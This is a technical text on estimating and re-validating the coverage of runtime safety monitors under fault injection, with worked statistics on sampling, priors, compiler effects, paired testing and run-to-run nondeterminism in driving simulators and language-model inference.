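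Importance sampling can turn a guided search into an estimate, provided that the search selects faults at random with known probabilities and every fault has some chance of selection. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) chooses bits to flip in a neural network according to how strongly each one influences the output. The share of critical faults among its selections was up to 15 times higher than with uniform sampling. It was designed to find damaging faults, so measuring coverage with it requires recording each selection probability and weighting the results accordingly. Weighting cannot correct the results of a search like DriveFI, which injects only the faults on its list and gives the others no chance of selection.

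### Bayesian estimates

A Bayesian calculation begins with a distribution for the coverage, called the prior, and updates it with the results. The beta distribution is convenient because the update is simple addition. If the prior is Beta(a, b) and the monitor catches x of n errors, then:

updated distribution = Beta(a + x, b + n − x)

Bowyer and colleagues use a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every coverage value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After 1,000 catches and no misses, the result is Beta(1001, 1), which gives a 63% probability that coverage exceeds 99.9%. This is almost exactly the confidence from the zero-miss rule. With a neutral prior and one class of fault, the Bayesian method therefore mainly changes how the number is interpreted.

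The Bayesian estimate is more useful when several uncertainties have to be combined. Engineers can draw a random coverage for each class from its beta distribution, draw a random set of class shares that fits the field data, calculate the weighted coverage, and repeat this many thousands of times. The 5th percentile of the results is a lower limit that includes the uncertainty in both the coverages and the shares. The method still works for classes with no misses, although the prior affects their result when there are few data.

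The prior can also include earlier evidence, but this is easy to misuse. With a Beta(2000, 1) prior, the same 1,000 catches give a 95% probability that the coverage exceeds 99.9%. That prior is equivalent to about 2,000 earlier catches without a miss, so it supplies two thirds of the evidence. Using it is reasonable only if those catches came from a monitor and controller similar enough to the present ones. Engineers should also report the result with a neutral prior, so that readers can see how much the new campaign contributed.

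### Faults that nobody injected

All these methods need every fault that can occur in service to have some chance of injection. If a class is missing from the list, its q is zero and its ratio p/q doesn't exist. Suppose the missing classes make up a share m of the faults in service:

true coverage = (1 − m) × coverage of listed faults + m × coverage of missing faults

A campaign with 10,000 errors and no misses gives a lower limit on coverage of 99.97% at 95% confidence. If 5% of real faults belong to a class that nobody injected, and the monitor catches none of them, true coverage could be as low as 95%, with a miss rate more than 160 times the interval's upper limit of 0.03%. Injecting another million faults from the same list would raise the lower limit for the listed faults but would not test the monitor on the other 5%.

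The interval also applies only to the conditions tested in the campaign. Ayatolahi (2021), in *Towards Accurate Estimation of Error Sensitivity in Computer Systems*, measured how often a flipped bit in data that a program was still using led to silent data corruption. The rate ranged from 20% to 50% across programs, and for most programs it changed significantly with the input. A team that injects every fault into the same sunny drive can get a very narrow interval but will have no data on how the monitor performs in rain.

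## Whether results carry over to another software configuration

After a fault-injection campaign ends, teams still fix bugs, update libraries and move to newer compilers, so the car ends up running a version of the software that has not been tested with injected faults. Repeating the whole campaign can take months of simulated driving, so engineers want to know when they can keep the old coverage figure. Experiments show that changing the inputs or rewriting the source code can change the results a great deal. Compiler settings usually have less effect, but the exceptions are hard to predict.

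### What can change

A change to the software can affect coverage by altering which faults become harmful errors and which of those errors the monitor catches. The comparison should also include inputs, even though they are not part of a software configuration, because a new release often comes with new roads or new users.

| What changes | Effect on which faults become errors | Effect on what the monitor catches |
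|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Different code runs, and data stay in memory for longer or shorter | Errors occur in situations that the monitor handles better or worse |
| Source code | There are new variables to corrupt and new bugs | A range check may no longer suit the values it receives |
| Compiler and its settings | Errors that redundant calculations used to absorb may reach the output | The compiler may delete or move a check, or change its timing |
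| Libraries | A new algorithm for the same function absorbs different errors | Error codes that the monitor relies on may change |
| Accelerator software, such as a GPU's compiler | The program uses different arithmetic units, and radiation disturbs some units more often than others | More or fewer faults end in a crash, which a watchdog can detect |
| Monitor thresholds | None, unless an alarm changes the drive | Both detections and false alarms change |

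A new threshold is the easiest change to handle. Suppose a monitor brakes when the time to collision falls below a limit, and the team recorded that time during runs with the monitor disconnected from the brakes. The team can then apply the new limit to the recordings and recount the detected faults without injecting the faults again. They also need to recount the false alarms in the fault-free runs.

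### How often a bit flip does harm

Most of the experiments measure error sensitivity, the probability that a flipped bit in data the program is still using causes silent data corruption. This helps engineers predict how many harmful errors a monitor will need to catch, but it does not measure the monitor's coverage.

Ayatolahi and co-workers at Chalmers University of Technology measured error sensitivity through the debug port of a microcontroller. They used 12,000 injections per campaign, which gives a margin of error of at most 0.9 percentage points. In one study, they ran four programs with nine inputs each. Error sensitivity varied most in a checksum program, where it differed by 30 percentage points between an empty input and one of 99 characters.

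Source code also affected error sensitivity. The researchers compared five programs that all count the 1s in a binary number but use different data types and methods, such as looking up part of the answer in a stored table. The programs' error sensitivities differed significantly.

Compiler optimisation had a weaker effect. Across twelve programs and GCC's four standard optimisation levels, optimised programs had only marginally higher error sensitivity than unoptimised ones. They also ran much faster, which gives radiation less time to flip a bit during each run. *Sources of Variations in Error Sensitivity of Computer Systems* (Ayatolahi, 2014), an earlier thesis on the same experiments, reports that running a program three times and taking a majority vote cut silent corruption from 25% to under 3% on average. That is a far larger effect than any compiler setting had.

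The researchers in the input study also grouped the inputs by the mix of machine instructions that the program executed in fault-free runs, and found that inputs in the same group had similar error sensitivities. A team could save work by using fault-free runs, which take little computing time, to pick a few contrasting inputs for fault injection. The finding is based on only four programs, so it would be wise to test a second input from some of the groups.

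Ashraf, Gioiosa and colleagues, in *Exploring the Effect of Compiler Optimizations on the Reliability of HPC Applications*, found a clearer effect of optimisation, but on crashes. They compiled four scientific programs at levels O0 (almost no optimisation) to O3 (the most) and injected 1,000 bit flips into each version, first on one computer and then on a cluster of 16. In LULESH, a simulation of shock waves, 1.6% of the flips caused a crash at O0, 4.8% at O1, 5.2% at O2 and 6.6% at O3. With 1,000 flips per version, the increase from O0 to O1 is too large to be chance, but the increase from O2 to O3 could be. Two of the other programs also crashed more often after optimisation, while the fourth showed no pattern. Silent corruption showed no clear trend in any of the four programs.

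The researchers attribute this to optimised code executing fewer instructions between writes to memory. A corrupted value in a register therefore has less time to be harmlessly overwritten before the program stores it and the error spreads.

More crashes can make a watchdog look better. Suppose 1% of flips cause silent corruption at every level, while crashes rise from 1.6% to 6.6%, as in LULESH. The coverage of a watchdog that catches every crash and nothing else would rise from 62% (1.6 / 2.6) to 87% (6.6 / 7.6), even though the watchdog is unchanged and the program fails more often.

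### The same compiler option with opposite effects

Learned controllers often run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own compilers. In *Assessing the Impact of Compiler Optimizations on GPUs Reliability*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and colleagues (2024) compiled eight programs with two versions of NVIDIA's compiler and nine sets of options, which gives 144 combinations. They did this for two generations of GPU. One of the programs multiplies matrices, the main operation in a neural network.

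The researchers first injected bit flips. For a typical program, the probability of silent corruption varied across compiler options by only about 15% around its average. But fault injection only measures what happens once a fault has occurred, and some arithmetic units suffer faults more often than others. When the researchers included each unit's fault rate, taken from earlier radiation tests, the variation rose to 34% on average and to about 100% for a program that simulates molecules.

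They then put the older GPU in a neutron beam and ran the matrix program. Full optimisation cut the rate of silent corruption by 63% with version 10.2 of the compiler but tripled it with version 11.3. The calculation based on bit flips and fault rates had predicted a reduction of just under 30% for both versions. The researchers point out that their predictions were within the same order of magnitude as the measurements, which is good for such a method. That accuracy is still not enough for a team deciding whether a new compiler makes a controller safer, because the method predicted a decrease for version 11.3 when the rate increased.

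Turning off the GPU's memory error correction had an even larger effect. With full optimisation, it multiplied silent corruption by 17.8 for the older compiler and 6.5 for the newer one. It also made silent corruption more common than crashes, whereas crashes were about as common or more common with the correction on. A watchdog would therefore catch a smaller share of the harmful errors with the correction off.

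### What happens to the monitor's coverage

There is less direct evidence on coverage. *Important factors affecting fault detection coverage in probabilistic safety assessment* (2014) describes an experiment with three small programs on the same 32-bit processor. The researchers forced every bit in 16 registers permanently to 0 and then to 1, giving 1,024 faults per program. They assumed that a watchdog would catch every run in which the program hung.

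The watchdog would have caught 62% of the faults that had any effect in a quick sort program, 40% in a bubble sort program and 21% in a matrix multiplication program. The first two programs both sort numbers, so even changing the algorithm for the same task can change coverage by more than 20 points. The paper concludes that nuclear engineers should not use one coverage figure for every safety system built on the same hardware platform. It also cites an experiment with smaller differences, in which one detection method's coverage was between 80% and 85% for three programs.

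When the researchers gave the quick sort program the same nine numbers in a different order, only 16 of the 1,024 faults had a different type of outcome. The researchers suggest from this that engineers may not need a separate coverage figure for each condition of a nuclear plant. But the program did much the same work on both inputs, whereas a protection system may run quite different code in an emergency. That is closer to the checksum program, where the length of the input made a difference of 30 points.

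In *Effect of Compiler Optimizations on the Error Resilience of Soft Computing Applications*, Thomas, Clapauch and Pattabiraman studied detectors built into six programs, including a video encoder and an image decoder. Small errors do little harm in these programs, so they counted only faults that badly spoiled the output. An algorithm selected important values in each program, and each detector recalculated one of these values and compared the results. The extra calculations could add at most 20% to the program's work.

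The researchers applied four compiler optimisations, one at a time, and injected 5,000 bit flips into every version. In 19 of the 24 combinations of program and optimisation, coverage was higher than in the unoptimised program or no more than 5% lower. In the other five, it fell by more than 5%, including two cases where it fell by about 12%.

One of those two cases was Swaptions, a program that prices financial contracts. The optimisation shortened much of the code but not a random-number function that had no detectors. A larger share of the faults then struck that function, and its share of the badly corrupted outputs rose from 22% to 40%. In the other case, the compiler added a new test in front of a loop. The placement algorithm put a detector on the new test, where it was useless, and no longer protected the condition that ends the loop.

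These results also show that error sensitivity is a poor substitute for coverage. In Swaptions, the optimisation reduced coverage but hardly changed error sensitivity, with 2.4% of bit flips badly spoiling the output before it and 2.5% afterwards. In Canneal, a chip-design program, the same optimisation raised the share of harmful flips from 3.3% to 4.6%, but the detectors' coverage stayed within the 5% limit.

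The 19 good results are weaker evidence than they appear. If 2.5% of flips cause harmful errors, 5,000 flips produce only 125 such errors. If coverage was 80%, the margin of error would be about 7 points in each version, so a real loss of more than 5% could easily go unnoticed.

Neither study used a working monitor. The nuclear researchers assumed a perfect watchdog, and Thomas and colleagues simulated their detectors by comparing logged values with those from a fault-free run. Neither study involved a vehicle to control or a physical deadline for an alarm. The studies show that coverage can change when the software does, but an engineer can't use them to predict how much a compiler update will change the coverage of a lidar brake.

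### How a higher percentage can hide more failures

Comparing two coverage percentages can mislead even when both are exact. Schirmeier and colleagues argue that engineers should never compare programs by coverage, which they define as the share of all possible faults that cause no failure. The 98.5% in the earlier example with four percentages is a coverage figure of this kind.

Their toy program stores the letters of the word "Hi" in two bytes of memory, reads them back and prints them. It takes eight processor cycles and uses 16 bits, so there are 8 × 16 = 128 possible single-bit faults. Each letter spends three cycles in memory before the program reads it, so 3 × 16 = 48 of these faults corrupt the output. The other 80 don't affect it, so coverage is 62.5%.

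The researchers then add four do-nothing instructions at the start of the program. It now takes 12 cycles and has 192 possible faults. The same 48 faults corrupt the output, but coverage has risen to 75%. Adding enough of these instructions could bring coverage arbitrarily close to 100%.

Coverage can return to 75% even when faults that the program never reads are left out. Schirmeier and colleagues show this by replacing the idle instructions with ones that read the two bytes and discard the values. The program then reads the extra faults, so they count as activated.

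The same thing happened to a real program, SYNC2, one of two small test programs protected with checksums and duplicate data. The protection raised its coverage from 87.1% to 98.8%, but made it run 32 times as long and use almost twice as much memory. The number of faults that caused a failure rose from 85.5 million to 502 million, so the protected program was almost six times as likely to fail in each run. The protection also looked successful by coverage in the other program, but there the running time hardly changed and the number of faults that caused a failure fell by a factor of about 1,600.

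Idle instructions do not affect detection coverage for hazardous errors, but easily caught errors can still distort it. Suppose a monitor catches 850 of 1,000 possible hazardous errors, or 85%. A new feature then adds 1,000 more, each as likely as the old ones, and the monitor catches 900 of them. Coverage rises to 87.5%, but the monitor now misses 250 errors instead of 150.

### Counting failures instead

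Schirmeier and colleagues propose comparing the number of faults that cause a failure. Let w be the number of possible faults (bits multiplied by cycles), F the number that cause a failure, and g the tiny probability that one particular bit flips in one particular cycle. The chance of a flip during a run is then about g × w, and the chance that this flip causes a failure is F / w. Multiplying the two gives:

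chance of failure per run ≈ (g × w) × (F / w) = g × F

The size of the fault space cancels out. On the same hardware g is the same for both programs, so the one with the smaller F is less likely to fail. When engineers test only a random sample, they have to scale the result up to the whole fault space:

estimated F = w × failures in the sample / faults in the sample

For example, the protected version of SYNC2 has 5.9 times as many failures as the original when sample results are scaled up to all possible faults. Random samples of 10,000 faults would give about 1,293 failures in the original and 124 in the protected version. This looks like a tenfold improvement only because the sample counts don't account for the protected version having 61 times as many possible faults.

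The formula depends on a simple fault model in which every bit of main memory is equally likely to flip at every moment and at most one bit flips per run. In this model, the processor has no caches and faults never affect the program's instructions. Ayatolahi, who recommends a similar count of silent corruptions, calls equal probabilities a crude assumption because a processor does not use the same circuits for all its data. The neutron-beam results show how much this assumption can matter on a GPU.

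Bugs and sensor faults don't fit the model at all, since a camera doesn't get dirty more often because the program uses more memory. When the fault list includes several classes, engineers can compare the two configurations by a rate:

missed hazards per hour = sum over the classes of (faults per hour × share that cause a hazard × share of those hazards that the monitor misses)

An hour is also a better unit than a run for a controller that repeats the same calculation for every camera frame. The hour should include the time the program spends waiting for the next frame, because stored weights can be corrupted then too.

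### Testing whether coverage has changed

Suppose a monitor caught 970 of 1,000 hazardous errors in the old configuration and 960 of 1,000 in the new one. The standard error of the difference combines the variances of the two estimates:

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 1,000 + 0.96 × 0.04 / 1,000) = 0.0082

The difference in coverage is −1.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about −2.6 to +0.6. The interval includes zero, so the results don't show a significant change. They also don't show that coverage stayed the same, because the interval includes a loss of 2 points. The results are compatible with anything from 16% fewer missed faults to about twice as many.

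An ordinary significance test assumes no change unless there is enough evidence against it, so a small campaign will usually find no significant change, which doesn't show that the old figure still holds. Equivalence testing requires the team to show that any change is acceptably small. Before the campaign, the engineers choose the largest change they could accept, and they claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the change lies within that margin. For a monitor, only a drop in the share of faults caught is dangerous, so the engineers can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the lower end of the interval rule out a drop larger than the margin.

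With a limit of 2 points, the new version in the example fails because the lower end of its interval is −2.6. Putting the whole 5% chance of error on that side, as for a one-sided coverage limit, raises the lower end only to −2.4, so the version still fails. With 4,000 errors per version and the same percentages, the interval would be −1.8 to −0.2. The new version would then pass even though the drop in coverage is statistically significant, because the largest loss in the interval, 1.8 points, is below the limit.

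Collecting 4,000 hazardous errors for such a test takes 250 days of simulation on one computer, at the rates in the earlier estimate for Apollo.

Pairing the faults can make the test much cheaper. A team can inject the same sensor fault into the same simulated drive with both versions, and then look only at the faults for which the results differ. Suppose that, out of 1,000 pairs, both versions miss 25 faults, the old version alone misses another 5, and the new version alone misses another 15. The totals are still 970 and 960 caught, but the standard error is now:

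√(5 + 15 − (15 − 5)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.0045

The interval shrinks to about −1.9 to −0.1, just enough to exclude a 2-point loss. McNemar's test is the corresponding significance test for paired results. Pairing works best for sensor faults and delayed messages. It is harder for memory faults, since a new build may store its variables elsewhere or not have the same variables. The calculation also requires faults that cause a hazard in both versions. Engineers should count the others separately, because a new version that creates more hazards is worse even if coverage stays the same.

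The acceptable loss of coverage should be based on the accident rate. A 2-point loss increases missed faults by two thirds for a monitor with 97% coverage, but makes them 21 times as frequent for one with 99.9%. At such high coverage, the comparison also requires an exact method.

### When to reuse results and when to rerun

The following procedure starts with the option that takes the least work. It applies if the team kept the final binaries, a record of every setting, and the results for each fault class.

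1. **Reuse the results if nothing that matters has changed.** Compare the final binaries instead of the build settings, because different settings can produce the same program. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues left out optimisation level O2 because it generated the same machine code as O3 for their programs. The libraries, model weights, thresholds and hardware options must also match, and so must the driving conditions and the mix of faults.

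2. **Reweight the results if only the mix has changed.** When the software is identical but some faults or driving conditions have become more common, combine the measured coverage of each class using the new shares. This works only for classes that the team has tested. If "town driving" meant daytime in the old campaign and now includes night, the night drives need injections of their own.

3. **Recount from recordings if only a threshold has changed.** The recordings must include the monitor's measurements, and the monitor must not have intervened during those runs. Mitigation coverage needs new runs, because the car will now start braking at a different moment.

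4. **Rerun some classes if the change affects one component.** After a fix to the object-tracking code, for example, rerun the faults that pass through that code. Then draw a random sample from all the other classes and compare it with the old results using a non-inferiority test. The sample is necessary because a change can have effects elsewhere. In Swaptions, coverage fell because of a function that nobody had edited.

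5. **Rerun everything if the change affects the whole program.** New compiler versions, optimisation levels and accelerator libraries belong here, and so does a redesigned monitor. New model weights do too, because they can change which mistakes the controller makes.

To rerun everything, the team checks that the fault list still fits the software, then draws a new random sample from the whole list. The sample can be smaller than the original if the team only needs to rule out a large drop in coverage. But if the safety calculation relies on coverage of at least 99.9%, the monitor must catch 2,995 hazardous errors in the new configuration without missing any. Catches from the old configuration do not count towards that number merely because a test found no significant difference between the two.

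## Measuring coverage when the same fault gives different outcomes

The calculations so far assume that the monitor either always catches a given fault or always misses it. The NRC methodology makes this assumption explicitly by modeling the computer under test as a deterministic state machine. Its present state and input determine what it does next, so the same fault always produces the same readings. This assumption often fails for a car with a learned controller. The monitor may catch a flipped weight in one simulated drive and miss the same flip, injected at the same moment, when engineers repeat the drive.

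### Where the variation comes from

Some controllers choose their outputs partly at random. A language model usually draws each token (a word or part of a word) from a probability distribution. The systems tested in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) include an elevator dispatcher that uses a genetic algorithm, a search method with random steps. The simulator was deterministic, but the dispatcher could assign different elevators when the same passengers arrived at the same times.

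Parallel arithmetic can give different results even when nothing is random. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in two different orders gives two different results in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in neural networks. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the split depends on the batch size, which is the number of requests the processor is handling together. The differences are tiny, but they can change a model's choice when two options are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model chose "know" over "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%. On a different setup, it chose "have" by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the rest of the answer differed.

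When several programs run in parallel, timing can change the outcome. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, found that the planner in the Apollo driving software always plans the same path from the same input. But the planner uses the latest messages it has received, so if a message arrives slightly late, the planner works from an older position for the car. In 20 simulations of one scenario, the car waited safely behind another vehicle 16 times, but cut it off and hit it the other four times.

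The simulator can add variation of its own. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA, a popular driving simulator, move randomly even when engineers fix the seed (the starting value for the random numbers).

Feedback then makes small differences grow, because each command changes the controller's next input. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin describe two runs of a CARLA scenario in which a neighbouring car cuts in. In one run, the neighbouring car accelerated past the test car before cutting in, and the crash ended the drive. In the other, it cut in while still behind, and the test car recovered from a milder collision.

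### Hard to predict or truly variable

A deterministic network can still be hard to predict, because changing a few pixels may change its steering command completely. But the same image always gives the same command, so each fully specified fault has a fixed outcome, even if finding it requires running the experiment, and the classical formulas work. They fail only if the outcome changes while the fault's specification stays the same.

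Whether the outcome changes can depend on what the specification includes. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) separates two effects in language models. A processor may add numbers in an unpredictable order, so that an exact repeat gives a different result, but this is uncommon in modern language models. More often, the result depends on the other requests in the batch. The server would repeat its answer exactly if the same requests arrived together again, but a user can't control other people's requests, so the answer varies for that user. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the conclusion that changing server load is the main cause, and that servers without graphics processors have the same problem.

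A car that runs its own network on one camera frame at a time avoids this problem because its batch size is constant, but a robot that sends its images to a shared server does not. Engineers can find out where variation arises by feeding the same recorded input to the controller many times, then repeating a whole simulated drive. If the controller's outputs are identical but the drives differ, the cause is timing or the simulator.

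Some variation belongs in the measurement because it also occurs on real roads. The campaign should include variation from message timing and unpredictable traffic about as often as it occurs in service. Engineers should remove variation that comes only from simulator bugs if they can. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios that Osikowicz and colleagues examined, repeated runs diverged almost immediately, which suggests that the simulator does not set up the scene the same way each time.

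### How much repeated runs differ

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab studied language models set to always choose the most probable token, which in theory removes all randomness. They sent the same prompt to a standard server 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. When they made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, they got the same answer every time.

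Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, again always choosing the most probable token. In bfloat16, one model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, compared with zero when using 32-bit numbers. Accuracy would probably vary less in a single deployed system, because normally only the batch size would change from one request to the next.

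Driving simulators differ widely in how repeatable their results are. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each CARLA scenario ten times and counted each type of safety violation, such as collisions or running red lights. The counts changed between runs in 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6%). Collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable results, perhaps partly because this version of CARLA has a known collision-detection problem. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator with a different driving network, the counts changed in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios.

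A simulation can vary between runs even without sensor noise. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes 30 repeats of an identical drive with the sensor noise removed. The runs still differed because the parts of the simulation ran in parallel and their computation times varied.

Huai and colleagues began with 658 simulated drives in which Apollo had a collision, and repeated each drive nine times with the same software. Each round reproduced 564 to 598 of the collisions, so 9 to 14% disappeared each time. Only 471 collisions occurred in all nine rounds.

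The same effect can make a useless repair look successful. If engineers change a monitor and then rerun only the faults it missed, it will catch some of them by chance. They should also rerun some faults it caught before, because it will miss some of those by chance too.

### A catch probability for each fault

When outcomes vary between runs, each fault has a catch probability p instead of a fixed 1 or 0. A p of 0.7 means the monitor catches the fault in 70% of runs. Coverage C is the average of p over all faults, weighted by how often each fault occurs in service.

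Suppose engineers draw n faults at random and run each one m times. The estimated coverage is the share of all nm runs in which the monitor catches the fault. Its variance has two sources:

1. For a fault with catch probability p, one run has variance p(1 − p). The average of m independent runs has variance p(1 − p) / m.
2. The faults themselves differ, which adds Var(p), the variance of p from fault to fault.
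3. Adding the two gives the variance of one fault's average. Since the estimate averages n independent faults, the sum is divided by n:

variance = [Var(p) + E(p(1 − p)) / m] / n

Here E means the average over all faults. With one run per fault, the bracket becomes Var(p) + E(p) − E(p²). Since Var(p) = E(p²) − C² and E(p) = C, this simplifies to C(1 − C), the same as for faults with fixed outcomes. The confidence intervals from the section on estimating coverage therefore still work if engineers run each randomly drawn fault once.

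Repeating the same faults is usually a poor use of computing time. Suppose coverage is 0.9, so C(1 − C) is 0.09, and 60% of this variance lies between faults. Then Var(p) is 0.054 and E(p(1 − p)) is 0.036. With a budget of 1,000 runs:

| Plan | Variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 faults, once each | (0.054 + 0.036) / 1,000 = 0.00009 | 0.0095 |
| 100 faults, ten times each | (0.054 + 0.0036) / 100 = 0.000576 | 0.024 |

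The 1,000 runs of these 100 faults give about as much information as 156 faults run once each. Even with unlimited repeats, the standard error would still be 0.023, because 100 faults are a small sample of all possible faults. A team that treats the 1,000 runs as independent will report a standard error of 0.0095 and make its confidence interval two and a half times too narrow. It can avoid this by calculating the share of runs caught for each fault and dividing the standard deviation of those 100 shares by √100.

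A small pilot with two runs per fault shows how much of the variance lies within faults. If the monitor catches a fault with probability p, two runs of that fault have different outcomes with probability 2p(1 − p). The within-fault variance, E(p(1 − p)), is therefore half the share of faults with one catch and one miss. In the example, about 7% of the pairs would have different outcomes.

### When repeats are worth it

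Repeats make sense if preparing a new fault costs much more than another run, for instance because each one requires a new build. The most efficient number of repeats is:

m = √[(cost of preparing a fault / cost of one run) × E(p(1 − p)) / Var(p)]

If preparing a fault takes 24 times as long as a run, the example gives √(24 × 0.036 / 0.054) = 4 runs per fault. In the time it takes to prepare 1,000 faults and run each once, the team could prepare about 893 faults and run each four times, which lowers the standard error from 0.0095 to 0.0084.

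Repeated runs are also necessary for assessing particular faults. Suppose a team turns a fault that the monitor once missed into a regression test. If p is 0.5, an unimproved monitor has an even chance of passing a single run. To show with 95% confidence that p is at least 0.9, the team needs the monitor to catch the fault in 29 consecutive runs.

Testing each fault repeatedly can reveal risks that the coverage figure doesn't show. Suppose one monitor always misses 10% of faults and always catches the rest, while another catches every fault 90% of the time. Both have 90% coverage. If a fault stays in the car and causes a hazard on each of ten drives before anyone repairs it, the chance of at least one miss is 10% for the first monitor and 65% for the second (1 − 0.9^10), assuming the second monitor's results on different drives are independent. However, faults that a monitor always misses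 are easier to reproduce and fix.

Shortening the drive may make repeated runs more consistent. When Valle and colleagues cut failing tests down to the parts needed to cause the failure, the shorter tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals. Engineers could start a simulation shortly before they inject the fault, as long as they still vary the starting situations.

### Why one golden run is no longer enough

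When fault-free runs differ from each other, a difference from the golden run no longer shows that the fault had an effect. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (Winter, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of four threads that add the items 0, 1, 2 and 3 to a shared list. The order doesn't matter, so [0, 1, 2, 3] and [3, 2, 1, 0] are both correct, but if the golden run produced the first list, a comparison would treat the second as corrupted.

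Normal variation between runs can badly distort a coverage figure. In the earlier example with 10,000 injected faults, if every run differed from the golden run because of normal variation, every fault would count as an error, and detection coverage would fall from 80% to 32%.

There are several substitutes, each with a drawback. The simplest is to fix the random seeds and use deterministic settings, so that runs with and without the fault differ only because of the fault. This does not control timing, and a fault can still change the random numbers the program draws. If the faulty program draws one extra number, every later draw from the same sequence changes.

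More importantly, fixed seeds and deterministic settings make the tested system differ from the deployed one. Suppose a controller samples its manoeuvres and chooses a dangerous one 5% of the time. If engineers make it always choose the most probable manoeuvre, it may never choose the dangerous one, so the monitor may never be tested on it. Using a new seed for each fault, instead of one seed throughout, preserves the random choices and tests more than one sequence of them.

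This objection doesn't apply to deterministic arithmetic if the deployed system uses it too, but such arithmetic takes more computing time. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for one method, whose results still differ between processor designs. *CoRun* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computing time, which fills each batch up to a constant size while the model generates its answer.

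Engineers can also replay recorded messages. Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, records the messages between Apollo's components during a drive, works out which ones the planner used for each decision, and feeds them to the planner again. It reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, while rerunning the whole drive reproduced only about 1,100 on average. If engineers inject a fault into the replay, they can be fairly sure that any new difference comes from the fault. But the recorded messages still describe the original drive, so if the fault makes the car brake late, the replay can't show whether the car would crash.

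Another option is a tolerance band, which ignores differences below a set size, but that size is difficult to choose. Huai and colleagues measured the distance between the original path and the repeated one, combined over all the points on the path. With a limit of 7 metres, ordinary reruns matched only 72% of the original paths, so the comparison would still flag 28% of paths with no injected fault. A wider band would flag fewer of these but also hide more real errors.

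Engineers can set the limits using a reference distribution built from many fault-free runs of the same scenario. For example, they could record the car's greatest distance from the centre of its lane in each of 99 fault-free runs. If the runs are independent, another fault-free run has a 1% chance of exceeding all 99 values, so a larger value in a faulty run is reasonable evidence of an error. At nine minutes per run, as with Apollo, the 99 runs take about 15 hours per scenario.

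Winter and colleagues also used repeated fault-free runs, but to learn rules that hold whatever order the threads run in. For the shared list, a rule might be that an item is in the list after a thread has added it. The rules detected between 10% and 97% of injected faults, depending on the program and the type of fault. When the rules detect few faults, real errors are left out of the denominator, so the coverage figure may be too high or too low.

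Engineers can also compare runs by their safety properties and ignore differences that don't lead to a hazard. Shin (2026), in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguishes a fault that changes the steering or throttle from one that makes the car break a safety rule it would otherwise have kept. Checking safety rules is less sensitive to harmless variation. All 220 CARLA scenarios varied in detail between runs, but 124 had the same violation counts in all ten runs.

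The other 96 did not, so engineers need to compare how often hazards occur with and without the fault, which again takes many runs. Safety properties also leave out errors that cause no hazard, so engineers can't use them to measure detection coverage for all errors. It makes sense to use recorded replay to check whether a fault corrupts a component's output, and safety properties in full simulations to check whether it endangers the car.

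### Alarms that would have occurred anyway

A monitor with frequent false alarms will sometimes raise one just after an injected fault, and a simple count will include that alarm as a catch. To correct for this, engineers need the share a of faulty runs with an alarm before the deadline and the share b of fault-free runs with an alarm in the same period. Let d be the probability that the monitor responds to the fault itself.

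An alarm occurs if there would have been one anyway (probability b), or if there would not have been one but the monitor responds to the fault (probability (1 − b) × d). Therefore:

a = b + (1 − b) × d

d = (a − b) / (1 − b)

If the monitor raises an alarm in 90% of faulty runs and 20% of fault-free runs, the corrected coverage is (0.90 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 87.5%. With 1,000 independent runs of each kind, the margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points.

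The formula assumes that background alarms and responses to the fault are independent, which may be wrong. For example, sun glare might cause false alarms and also hide the effects of the fault from the monitor. True coverage could be as low as 70%, if the monitor would have missed the fault in every run with a background alarm, or as high as 90%, if it would have caught the fault in all those runs. Calculating the correction separately for each driving condition, such as glare, rain and night, makes the assumption more plausible. The formula doesn't correct for alarms caused by the injector, which engineers should check for with null faults.

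The period over which engineers count alarms greatly affects the measured coverage. Suppose false alarms occur at random about once every 20 seconds. The chance of at least one is about 4% within a deadline of 0.8 seconds, but 95% over a 60-second run. If engineers count alarms over the whole run, almost every fault will appear to be caught, and the correction will have little information to use.

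### Injecting faults into language-model agents

Agents built on language models combine several of these problems. They plan a task, call software tools and pass work to each other, so one different word early on can change the rest of the run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether language models can recognise faults from the records of such runs.

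The researchers used five applications, including one that answers database questions and one that writes books. They injected ten types of fault, such as a failed tool, a 15-second delay, corrupted data, a task sent to the wrong agent, or a safety check that approves a forbidden request. Each application had five inputs, and the researchers ran each input once without a fault and once with each type of fault. This produced 25 records without a fault and 250 with one.

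To separate the effects of the faults from the model's own variation, the researchers ran all the agents on the same model on a local server and always selected the most probable token. They injected faults only at the boundaries between the agents and the tools, models and other agents they used. They compared each faulty run with the fault-free run of the same input to check that the fault had left the expected trace. If it had not, they corrected the injection, because dropping the case would have favoured easy faults. Before testing the detectors, they removed all markers that would reveal the answer.

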